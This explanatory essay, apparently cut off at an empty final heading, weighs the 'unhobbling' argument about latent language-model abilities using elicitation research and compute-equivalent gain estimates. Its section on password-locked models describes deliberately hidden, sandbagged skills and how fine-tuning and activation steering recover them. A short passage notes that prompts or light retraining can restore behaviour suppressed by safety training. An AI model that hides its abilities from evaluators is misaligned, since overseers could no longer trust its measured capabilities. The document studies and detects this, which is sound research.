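# The unhobbling argument: whether removing constraints releases general ability that language models already have

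## What does the unhobbling argument claim?

"Unhobbling" means changing how a language model is set up or used so that it can apply more of its ability, without improving the underlying model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems, popularized the term in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length series of essays. He argued that chatbots at the time had large raw abilities but lacked the time, memory, tools and access to apply them. He expected chatbots to become something close to remote colleagues if developers removed those constraints.

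Such a change can improve a model's results in several ways. It may release an ability the model already had. The tool, the surrounding software or the added computation may instead supply the ability, or further training may teach it. The word "unhobbling" implies that the ability was already there, and much of the disagreement over the essay is about whether it was.

### The basic terms

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the GPT-4 base model from OpenAI as an agent and added an example of agent behaviour to the prompt.

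Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Other forms of reinforcement learning reward the model for a correct result, such as code that passes its tests. All of these methods change the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, whereas adding a new prompt or tool does not.

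A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can break a long calculation into easy steps. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer unless a program adds it to the window.

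A tool is a program, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that the model can call by writing a command. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its context. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* defines scaffolding to also include programs that pass information between several copies of one model.

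### A third source of progress

Aschenbrenner set out the argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his series. He imagined a mathematician who must answer a hard problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Anyone would do badly under that rule on all but the simplest problems, and the result would be a poor measure of how much mathematics the person knows. He pointed out that people had used language models this way until recently. When researchers prompted the models to work step by step, the models solved much harder problems. He concluded that the models already had the ability and that an obvious obstacle had hidden it.

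Aschenbrenner placed unhobbling beside two sources of progress that are easier to measure. The computation used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year, and better algorithms were reducing the computation needed for a given result at about the same rate. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. He expected it to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of five. That would roughly repeat the jump from GPT-2, which in 2019 could occasionally produce a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 in 2023.

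Unhobbling does not appear on his chart of effective compute. He called it the hardest of the three to quantify, though he judged its gains to be of at least roughly similar size. He defined it as fixing obvious ways in which models are held back, "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools". A latent capability is an ability that a model is said to have but does not show under present conditions. The definition also includes tools, which can improve a model's results without unlocking a latent capability. Someone given a calculator gets more sums right, but it would be odd to call the whole improvement a talent that the person had all along.

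Researchers had described the same techniques before without making this claim. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed them as "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection (generating several answers and choosing among them) and data generation. "Post-training" describes only when a developer applies a technique, whereas Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" also suggests a reason why it works.

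*Situational Awareness* lists a mix of past successes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned base models into usable chatbots, and human raters preferred a small model with this training to a far larger one without it. That result measures preference, and raters can prefer a model simply because it answers the user's question. Chain of thought improved mathematics and reasoning. Scaffolding went further in the same direction by having one copy of a model draft a plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them. With a simple scaffold, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did without one. ChatGPT also gained a web browser and the ability to run code.

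Context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. OpenAI had also raised GPT-4's scores in mathematics and science since releasing the model. Aschenbrenner cited the view of John Schulman, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, that better post-training had unlocked latent ability.

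These cases support the idea of release to very different degrees. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the clearest support, because the weights stay the same and the model gets no outside information, although it does perform more computation. In the Kalamang case, the knowledge of the language came from the books, and the model supplied the ability to learn from them. Further post-training changes the weights, so a higher mathematics score alone doesn't show whether training uncovered a skill or created one.

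### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner thought that models in mid-2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory and could use a computer only through a few limited tools. They mostly answered without thinking first, like a person made to write an essay in one pass without revising. They worked in short exchanges, so they could not spend a week researching a problem, consulting people and writing a report. They knew almost nothing about the particular user, company or job. He proposed three remedies.

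The first concerns onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or message history or met the team. Such an employee is of little use at first but becomes much more useful within a month. A very long context window might let a company give the model the equivalent of that month's experience.

Aschenbrenner next described what he called the test-time compute overhang. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, as opposed to during training. He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and asked what it might do with millions, equivalent to months. He was encouraged by results from the board game Hex, where a smaller model with more computation during play had matched a much larger one. Language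 models could not use that many tokens because they went off course or got stuck after a while. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to notice mistakes, make plans and search among possible solutions. He called this an outer loop, a process of deliberate control running on top of the model's quick responses.

The last remedy, which he considered the most straightforward, was to let models use a computer as a person does, with video calls, email, shared documents and ordinary applications. He expected models that process images as well as text to make this possible without anyone having to build each tool separately.

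Together these steps were to produce a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn its way around, message colleagues and complete projects that take a person weeks. He also expected a commercial jump, because firms would still be rebuilding their workflows to use weaker systems when a system arrived that could fit into existing workflows. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, his test for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

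### The argument in premises

Aschenbrenner did not state the argument formally, but it can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion, each of which can be tested separately.

1. The raw ability exists. Models of GPT-4's class already have most of the intelligence that much office work requires, even where their results do not show it. The test is to say what it means for a model to have a capability it does not display, and then to find out whether post-training draws abilities out of the base model or puts them in.

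2. The ability is general. A model with a large stock of separate skills could yield many specialised products and still no all-purpose worker. This premise predicts that a scaffold's gains carry over to tasks and models for which nobody designed it, and that access to a computer helps across many kinds of software.

3. The constraint is separable from the ability. Developers can add time, context or tools and leave the intelligence as it was. Against this stands the possibility that thinking time adds computation the model otherwise lacks, that tools and documents bring in answers from outside, or that a scaffold does part of the problem-solving itself.

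4. Removing the constraint is cheap beside pretraining. Aschenbrenner wrote that these techniques often use only a fraction of pretraining compute. The size of the gains matters here, and so does the amount of training that produced them.

5. General work therefore follows. The direct test is whether the remote worker has appeared.

The forecast does not depend on every premise. Suppose that long projects require skills no base model has, and that reinforcement learning can teach them at moderate cost. The first premise would be false for those skills, but the remote worker could still arrive on time. The forecast could also fail even if the first premise were true, if companies needed something that neither the model nor its software provided. So if the forecast came true, that would be only partial evidence for the explanation.

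### The concessions

Aschenbrenner makes his most damaging concession in a footnote of *Situational Awareness*. He asks why a model would have learned to reason over long periods and correct its own errors, given that the internet holds very few records of someone's complete train of thought over a month's work. Unlocking the capability, he writes, "will require a new kind of training, for it to learn these extra skills". But if the model has to learn these skills, the training adds an ability instead of unlocking one the model already has.

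On one reading, they fit together. A base model may be able to find a mistake when someone points to the faulty line, and to write a plan when someone asks for one, but lack the habit of doing these things unprompted and at the right moment. Training could instil that habit, which would bring a much larger body of existing knowledge into use. The main text supports this reading, since Aschenbrenner wrote there that the model already has most of the raw capabilities and needs a few extra skills to put them together.

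That claim is coherent but weaker than the thought experiment suggests. The mathematician already knows how to work through a problem and needs only permission and paper. For long projects, the concession means that removing constraints is not enough, so the argument depends on the taught part being small, needing little computation and helping with many kinds of task. If the training needed computation on the scale of pretraining, or improved only the kinds of task that developers trained on, little would remain of the claim that models had merely been held back.

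Another difficulty is that Aschenbrenner gave reinforcement learning two roles. In discussing the "data wall", the prospect that developers run out of internet text, he recalled how AlphaGo first imitated expert Go players and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He called the equivalent step for language models the key to surpassing human-level intelligence. In that account, reinforcement learning creates ability that imitation did not provide. In his account of unhobbling, a closely related technique counts as releasing ability that pretraining had already produced. We therefore cannot tell from the technique alone whether it creates ability or releases it.

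His other concessions qualify the forecast more than the explanation. He wrote that the remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better", and that unhobbling might fall short, producing expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He also said that the error bars were large and that progress could stall for lack of data, but he still wrote that the world was on course for AGI by 2027.

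### Early objections and the reply

Some early readers objected to the word "unhobbling." The commentary *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* rejects it as the right way to think about scaffolding, but leaves open how much the choice of word matters. The choice may matter little for the forecast, but it matters a good deal for the explanation, because a scaffold that breaks a problem into parts and checks the results contains decisions that its programmers made.

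Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that internet access does not make a model better at deciding which tool to use, when to use it or which source to believe. Chain of thought similarly depends on the model choosing the right sub-questions and answering each one correctly. In his view, both supposed remedies presuppose the general intelligence they were meant to unlock. He also noted that Aschenbrenner made his case for unhobbling in terms of what could happen or seemed possible.

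Kannegieter's evidence is weaker than his logic. To show that models had not learned underlying rules, he cited GPT-4's failure to exceed 10% accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. But many people would also fail without paper, and lacking paper is exactly the kind of constraint Aschenbrenner had in mind. Without an independent criterion for having an ability, neither side can be proved wrong, because a defender can attribute any failure to a hobble not yet removed and a critic can attribute any success to the tool.

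Kannegieter also objected to the premise of generality. Go has a clear winner, so a program can learn from the result of every game, but most work has no such reward criterion. The speaker in a talk that Aschenbrenner himself cited had raised the same difficulty. Training a model to correct errors in code, where tests show whether a fix works, might do little to improve how it handles an ambiguous request from a manager. The essay has no worked-out answer to this objection.

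The step from chatbot to agent also troubled the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the day the series came out, he asked where the training data would come from. Internet text explains why a model can answer questions, he argued, but there is no comparable store of data for learning to follow a video call or work out from a Slack conversation what a project is about. He also asked why anyone should expect this to be easy, since few animals reason deliberately and evolution took a long time to produce the ones that do.

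Aschenbrenner replied that models might have "only a few extra tokens to learn", namely those they would use to announce a plan, notice an error or criticise their own draft. He granted that models could not yet do these things. He compared a model to a driver who runs on autopilot most of the time but asks a passenger to be quiet at a confusing junction. Developers could keep improving the autopilot until it almost never failed, or they could teach the model when to stop and think.

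The second route is appealing because small error rates add up over long tasks. If errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it still fails almost one time in ten. A model that corrects most of its own mistakes could do far better without becoming more accurate at each step.

He also answered the comparison with evolution, telling Patel that pretraining gives a model rich internal representations of the world, so reinforcement learning would not start from nothing. He thought robotics had been harder partly because robots lacked this head start. People likewise spend years being taught before they can teach themselves, and he thought models were just reaching the point where they could do the same.

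This is Aschenbrenner's best available reply, and it rebuts the charge that he overlooked the step. It makes success plausible but doesn't show that it would be easy. A model that knows a great deal about the world may still need more than a short course of training to show good judgement over weeks of work, and the comparison with students doesn't show how long the course must be. He estimated the wait at between six months and three years.

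## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not display?

Aschenbrenner's mathematician clearly still knows mathematics when she has to answer instantly, because she studied for years and will solve the problem once she has paper. We have no such history for a language model that fails a task. To say that it has the ability anyway, we need a criterion that could also show that it doesn't.

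### Competence and masked abilities

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence from their performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* defines the two more generally. Competence is roughly what someone can do under favourable conditions, and performance is what they actually do when extraneous factors affect them. For example, a screen in front of a page stops people from reading it but doesn't take away their ability to read.

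Philosophers note that physical objects can also have properties they do not display. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, although it will survive a fall, because the packing only masks its fragility.

Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). If a filter catches every harmful text before a user sees it, the model and filter together cannot deliver such text, but the model can still write it. In their terms, the model keeps a generic ability but lacks the specific ability in that deployment. Aschenbrenner's premise is about generic ability, whereas employers pay for specific ability, so a firm could rightly find a chatbot useless for its work without refuting him.

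The comparison with the glass has a weak point. We call a packed glass fragile because unpacked glasses of the same kind have broken. In 2024, nobody had removed a language model's constraints and found that it could do a month of office work, so the claim that models already had this ability was a hypothesis.

### What would happen if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin think that machine-learning researchers mostly assume a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the procedure that picks words from the model's output. This rule allows for abilities that some conditions hide, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. But it also counts coincidental success as ability. For example, a chatbot told to answer 57 to every question will give the right answer to 23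 + 34 without doing any addition.

One definition of a model's abilities adapts a condition that philosophers have long applied to people, that someone can do a thing if they would do it were they to try. Under this definition, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across many queries: if aiming at X best explains the model's output, then the model succeeds at X.

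Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, a term that here implies nothing about will or intention. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The chatbot with orders to say 57 fails this test. A model can pass the test and still get its sums wrong, in which case it counts as trying but failing.

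To test whether a model has a capability, a researcher generates many queries, runs them under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that do not count as attempts. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Under this analysis, techniques that appear to have similar effects can work in different ways. Worked examples in a prompt help mainly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Chain-of-thought prompting raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. When developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to stop a model from writing hate speech, the model attempts it less often but seems to keep the ability, since clever prompts or light further training restore the behavior.

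Whether a model has a capability it does not display depends largely on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as the conditions it runs under. If a written chain of thought is only a condition, then any model that solves a problem by writing out the steps could already solve it by definition, regardless of what the writing contributed. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), by contrast, produces a new model, so success afterward is only indirect evidence about the old one. They also suggest that an elaborate scaffold, one that chains many calls to a model, changes the architecture and so creates a new model. On that view, a scaffolded agent's success does not automatically show what the model could do without the scaffold.

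Harding and Sharadin point out several difficulties with the account. Their test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. In translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so an evaluator has few harmless changes to try. If a model attempts a task on only a few queries, its success on those few is weak evidence that it has the ability. They also imagine training that works so well that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. We would then want to say that the training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried.

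The last difficulty is worse for the kind of work Aschenbrenner had in mind. On a week-long project, keeping to the goal, noticing errors and returning to the plan are a large part of the skill. By the behavioural test, a model that loses track of the goal after an hour has stopped trying. An evaluator who discards its later output as a non-attempt leaves out the failure and credits the model with an ability that nobody has observed. For long tasks, then, saying that a model would succeed if it tried can assume that it has the ability in dispute.

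### Task demands and fair comparison

Psychologists have faced the same problem when testing children. A child who understands a concept may still fail a test of it because she misunderstood the question or could not hold all the information in mind. They call these extra burdens task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands also hide the abilities of language models, and whether the effect is larger in weaker models.

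They gave models the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form. In one comparison, a model either had to write the answer or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The problems included patterns of digits and trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50.

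In the other comparison, on language, Hu and Frank either asked a model directly which of two sentences was more grammatical or measured which one it assigned the higher probability. They also compared the model's ordinary prediction of the last word of a passage with its answer when asked explicitly what word should come next.

Models did better in the less demanding form, and the difference was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training. A small model can answer a direct question about grammar incorrectly even when its probabilities already reflect the grammar being tested.

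This is good evidence that a model can fail at a task it is able to do, since nobody retrained the models or gave them tools. But it gives the unhobbling argument only limited support, because the gap shrank as models grew. If that pattern held, leading models would have less undisplayed ability of this kind than small ones do. The tests were also short, and they did not examine the effect of adding memory and computer access, which Aschenbrenner lists as missing.

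Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Writing out an answer is incidental for a researcher testing whether a model can detect an analogy, but it is the task itself for a worker who has to deliver a report. Choosing an answer is also not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

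Comparisons between people and machines raise the same issue. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone uses Chomsky's distinction to ask when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial. Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing models on identical prompts is not automatically fair, because a prompt that suits one model may hamper another. They would look for the conditions under which each model does best.

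Another distortion, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of, is "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Kannegieter's arithmetic example could be criticized for this. Giving both sides paper, or both a calculator, would make the comparison fair, but it wouldn't show where the ability comes from.

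### Does the idea become trivial?

If an evaluator may search for the best conditions, the notion of a capability risks becoming empty, because any system could be said to have any capability with enough help. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. Some run of the program would produce any given correct answer, yet nobody would say that the program can do chemistry. Similarly, any model that can copy text could give expert answers if the prompt contained them.

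The same freedom lets a defender of the unhobbling argument blame every failure on a constraint that has not yet been removed. Searching for a better prompt cannot settle whether that is true, because nobody can try every prompt.

The conditional analysis excludes the crude cases, since the random program does not respond to the question and the model with the answer in its prompt is copying. It does not exclude a harder case, in which a programmer's scaffold divides a problem into pieces and the model genuinely attempts and solves each one.

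A better defence is to measure how much information the change adds. A prompt's length limits how much it can add. A fixed instruction of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 166 bits, while an answer key for 1,000 questions, each with four equally likely options, takes 2,000 bits. If the instruction lifts a model from chance to a nearly perfect score on those questions, most of the answers cannot have come from the instruction.

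For fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a measure in bits. A model goes through training examples one at a time. Before each update, the researchers record the cost of the correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one eighth costs three. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

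EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much reusable information the model absorbed from training. Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to input xᵢ, given the weights θᵢ₋₁ that the model had just before that example. The number of examples is n, and L_test(θ*) is the trained model's average loss on examples outside the training set.

Suppose a model needs 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits to encode four training examples in turn, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example. The excess is 20 − 4 = 16 bits. Another model needs 3, 1, 1 and 1 bits and ends at the same level, so its excess is 2 bits. Both models now perform equally well, but the first had far more to learn. If the training answers are random, the excess stays near zero however long training lasts, because those answers don't help the model predict new ones.

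A model that already has a skill may need only a hint about which skill to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example can show which one is wanted. They expect elicitation to take few bits of information in total, and the number of bits per example to fall steadily as the training set grows. When a model is taught a new skill, the number per example can rise for a while, because the model may have to learn several parts of the skill before it can generalise.

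The first results fit this view. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models and to tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how much of the model could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Such a small change can add little new knowledge, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of what those tasks required. However, the fully fine-tuned model was the benchmark, so the result doesn't show any hidden ability beyond what fine-tuning can reach.

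The measure depends on the training algorithm, and it tracks improvement in the model's predictions without showing how the model achieves it. Donoway and colleagues built it for training on given answers and have not extended it to reinforcement learning, which Aschenbrenner hoped would enable models to carry out long projects. It also produces a scale with no natural point separating the release of an existing ability from the teaching of a new one.

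A second sign of latent ability is that the helpful change is generic. "Check your work" suits any task, whereas a list of common pitfalls in tax returns adds knowledge of tax. A researcher can test what the help contributed by corrupting it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, compares success on a task under three conditions: with no help, with correct results for the preliminary steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model has to read figures off a chart and average them. If it succeeds only when given the correct figures, it can average but cannot read the chart, and the help did that step for it.

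A model must also succeed reliably to have a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. The model effectively cannot solve tasks whose probability is below a bound close to zero, and it dependably solves those above a higher threshold. A success on a task between the two may be a lucky guess, so pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, does not establish an ability by itself.

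*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) adds that success should survive small changes in the wording of the question and the prompt. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (editing the model's internal signals) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This distinction is easy to apply, but the work on information suggests that it counts some latent capabilities as absent. When one training example is enough to produce a skill, the training has probably released an ability the model already had.

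Finally, the model should also succeed at tasks that neither the prompt nor its training covered. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a high score could come from recall alone. In another of their cases, the early language model BERT did well on tests of logical inference, largely by accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers tested it on new examples where this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

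These tests make the claim of hidden ability falsifiable. Anyone who blames a model's failure on a remaining constraint has to name that constraint in advance and predict that a small, generic change will make the model succeed reliably on new tasks. If the change does nothing, or works only when it contains much of the solution, the claim is wrong for that constraint and ability.

### Released, supplied or taught

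These tests help show whether a change released an ability the model already had, supplied it from outside, or taught it through training. The model loses a supplied ability when the outside source is removed, but keeps one it learned in training.

Take an imaginary model that has to multiply 4,739 by 862 and answer at once. It gets the product wrong.

When the model is allowed to write out its steps, it multiplies 4,739 by 2 to get 9,478, by 60 to get 284,340 and by 800 to get 3,791,200, then adds these to reach 4,085,018. Nobody changed the weights or gave the model any of these results, and the instruction to show its working would suit any multiplication problem. If the model does as well on new pairs of numbers, it already had the procedure, and the instruction released it. But writing out the steps also let the model store intermediate results and do more computation, so the gain comes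 partly from the procedure it already had and partly from these extra resources.

Suppose the model gets a calculator instead. It enters the two numbers, and the calculator returns 4,085,018. The calculator does the multiplication, but the model still has to recognise that the question calls for it and enter the right figures. To test whether the model can do any of the arithmetic itself, a researcher could rig the calculator to return 4,085,081. If the model repeats the wrong number, it has shown that it can use a calculator, but not whether it can multiply. If it objects that the product must end in 8 because 9 × 2 is 18, it has done a little arithmetic of its own.

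Suppose instead that the model has no calculator and is trained on worked cases until it gets such products right. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the training taught the model a method or got it to use one it already had. If ten examples are enough, and the model then handles longer numbers than any in the training set, it probably knew the method and only learned when to apply it. If it needs 50,000 examples and fails when one of the numbers is a digit longer, the training taught it a narrow skill.

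Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then trained them on another task. The earlier teaching reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the later training looked like elicitation. The same training can therefore teach one model a new ability and elicit an existing ability in another, depending on what each has already learned.

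### Skills hidden on purpose

When an ordinary model doesn't display a skill, nobody knows for certain whether the skill is hidden or absent. Researchers have worked around this by hiding a skill themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password. The training included wrong passwords so that the model would show the skill only with the right one. Researchers can then try to recover the skill without the password and measure how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores they close.

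Fine-tuning recovered such skills reliably. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other techniques on models of this kind. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering was ineffective.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reversed the earlier conclusion about steering, at least for multiple-choice questions. Earlier attempts had added a push to the model's internal signals. Le and colleagues instead set certain signals to the values they take when the same model answers honestly. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap and matched fine-tuning without changing any weights. In the model whose lock they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low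 until the signal passed a threshold, then rose sharply.

The method recovered only 44% of the gap in one of the models Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It worked on three models built for programming but was fragile on a general reasoning model. It failed on a model with a different defence, called circuit-breaking, which diverts the internal signals again each time the model runs.

These experiments show that researchers can often recover a skill when one is there, but not how often ordinary failures hide skills, because every locked model contained its skill by design. The locks were also unusually easy to undo. Training had placed something like a switch over an intact ability, and Le and colleagues could get the right setting from the same model in its honest state. A model that has never completed a month-long project has no such state to copy from. And if an ordinary model improves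 after fine-tuning on good examples, the examples may have taught it the skill rather than uncovered one it already had.

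## How large are the gains, and what can their size show?

Aschenbrenner judged the gains from unhobbling to be at least roughly as large as those from more computation or better algorithms. Comparing gains requires a common scale, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may reflect a much bigger improvement than ten on a quiz. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring each gain by how much more training computation the original model would have needed to do equally well.

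### The compute-equivalent gain

They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). An evaluator first measures the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, then adds the technique and measures the new performance p*. The next step is to estimate C′, the training computation at which a model of the same family would reach p* without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

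CEG = C′ / C

One of their own calculations concerns a verifier, a second model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. Most verifiers learn only from whether the final answer was right. When researchers trained one on human judgements of every step, the score rose by about 8 percentage points. Without this feedback, a model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much computation scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one. If each multiplication of computation by a given factor adds the same number of points, then 8 points is 8/20 of the way to a 200-fold increase:

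CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The result depends heavily on how much the extra computation helps. If the larger model had been only 10 points better, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. A high figure can therefore mean that a technique works well or that more training does little to raise scores on that test.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had too few data points to draw a curve. In those cases they looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier outperformed a 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training computation.

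Their estimates cover all five categories. The table shows a selection, with the amount of any one-time extra training and the change in computation per answer.

| Category | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
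| Prompting | Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 or more on some tests; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches among possible attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that picks from 100 attempts | Over 26 on mathematics problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
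| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Data | Orca, a small model trained on explanations from larger ones | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Later writers quote different ranges, partly because Davidson and colleagues gave several. Their online summary begins with a range of 5 to 20 times but later gives 5 to 30 times, which Aschenbrenner used. The paper also describes gains of one or two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. Many of the underlying figures are only lower bounds, so the upper end of each range is not a reliable maximum.

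The computation figures support Aschenbrenner's premise that these techniques require little computation compared with pretraining. Extra training typically took less than 1% of the original computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. But several of the techniques that need little or no training use far more computation for every answer, which matters to a company that wants millions of answers.

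### Similar gains from different causes

The size of a gain does not show whether a technique released an ability, supplied it or taught it. Chain of thought, Toolformer and Orca all had gains of roughly ten- to twentyfold. Much of the gain from chain of thought may come from ability the model already had, whereas Toolformer could use a calculator for arithmetic. Orca trained on millions of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so teaching is the obvious explanation, although the training may also have drawn out some existing skill.

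A gain on one test does not show that a technique improves general ability. More pretraining tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique may raise a benchmark score as much as five times the training computation would, yet be less useful overall than that extra computation. Toolformer could use a translation system but showed no significant improvement in translation.

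Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found the same unevenness in about 7,000 models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pretraining computation. Base models already came close to that score on a test of broad knowledge, but fell far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Comparing ordinary base models with the best of many post-trained ones somewhat exaggerates the effect of post-training, but that bias cannot easily explain why the gap is so much larger on some tests than on others.

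They also checked whether the boundary moved as developers' methods improved. In data running to March 2025, a boundary fitted to earlier models also fit the next generation on four of the six benchmarks, with coverage within about two percentage points of the intended level. Mathematics was the clear exception, as the attainable score for a given amount of pretraining computation rose steadily. If better post-training were releasing a large general reserve of ability, we might expect the boundary to rise on more of the tests. But the benchmarks do not involve long projects, so they could miss the improvement that mattered most to Aschenbrenner.

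Even for chain of thought, the clearest case for release, much of the measured gain may come from the choice of models and tests. Aschenbrenner equated the technique to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. Davidson and colleagues' ninefold estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. A large model trained on enough text would have scored higher without chain of thought, which would have lowered the estimate.

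An appendix repeats the calculation with Anthropic models that probably did not have this flaw. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. Without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on the eighth test, a set of algebra problems, so the ratio had no meaning there. Chain of thought still raised the larger model's score on that test by more than ten points. The other tests were less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop, and chain of thought may help much more in mathematics than elsewhere.

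The measure often cannot be applied to agents. No amount of extra pretraining lets a language model run code or browse the web without tools, so C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. They also note that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best, and that the same technique may help a larger model more or less than a smaller one.

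### Why the gains do not add up

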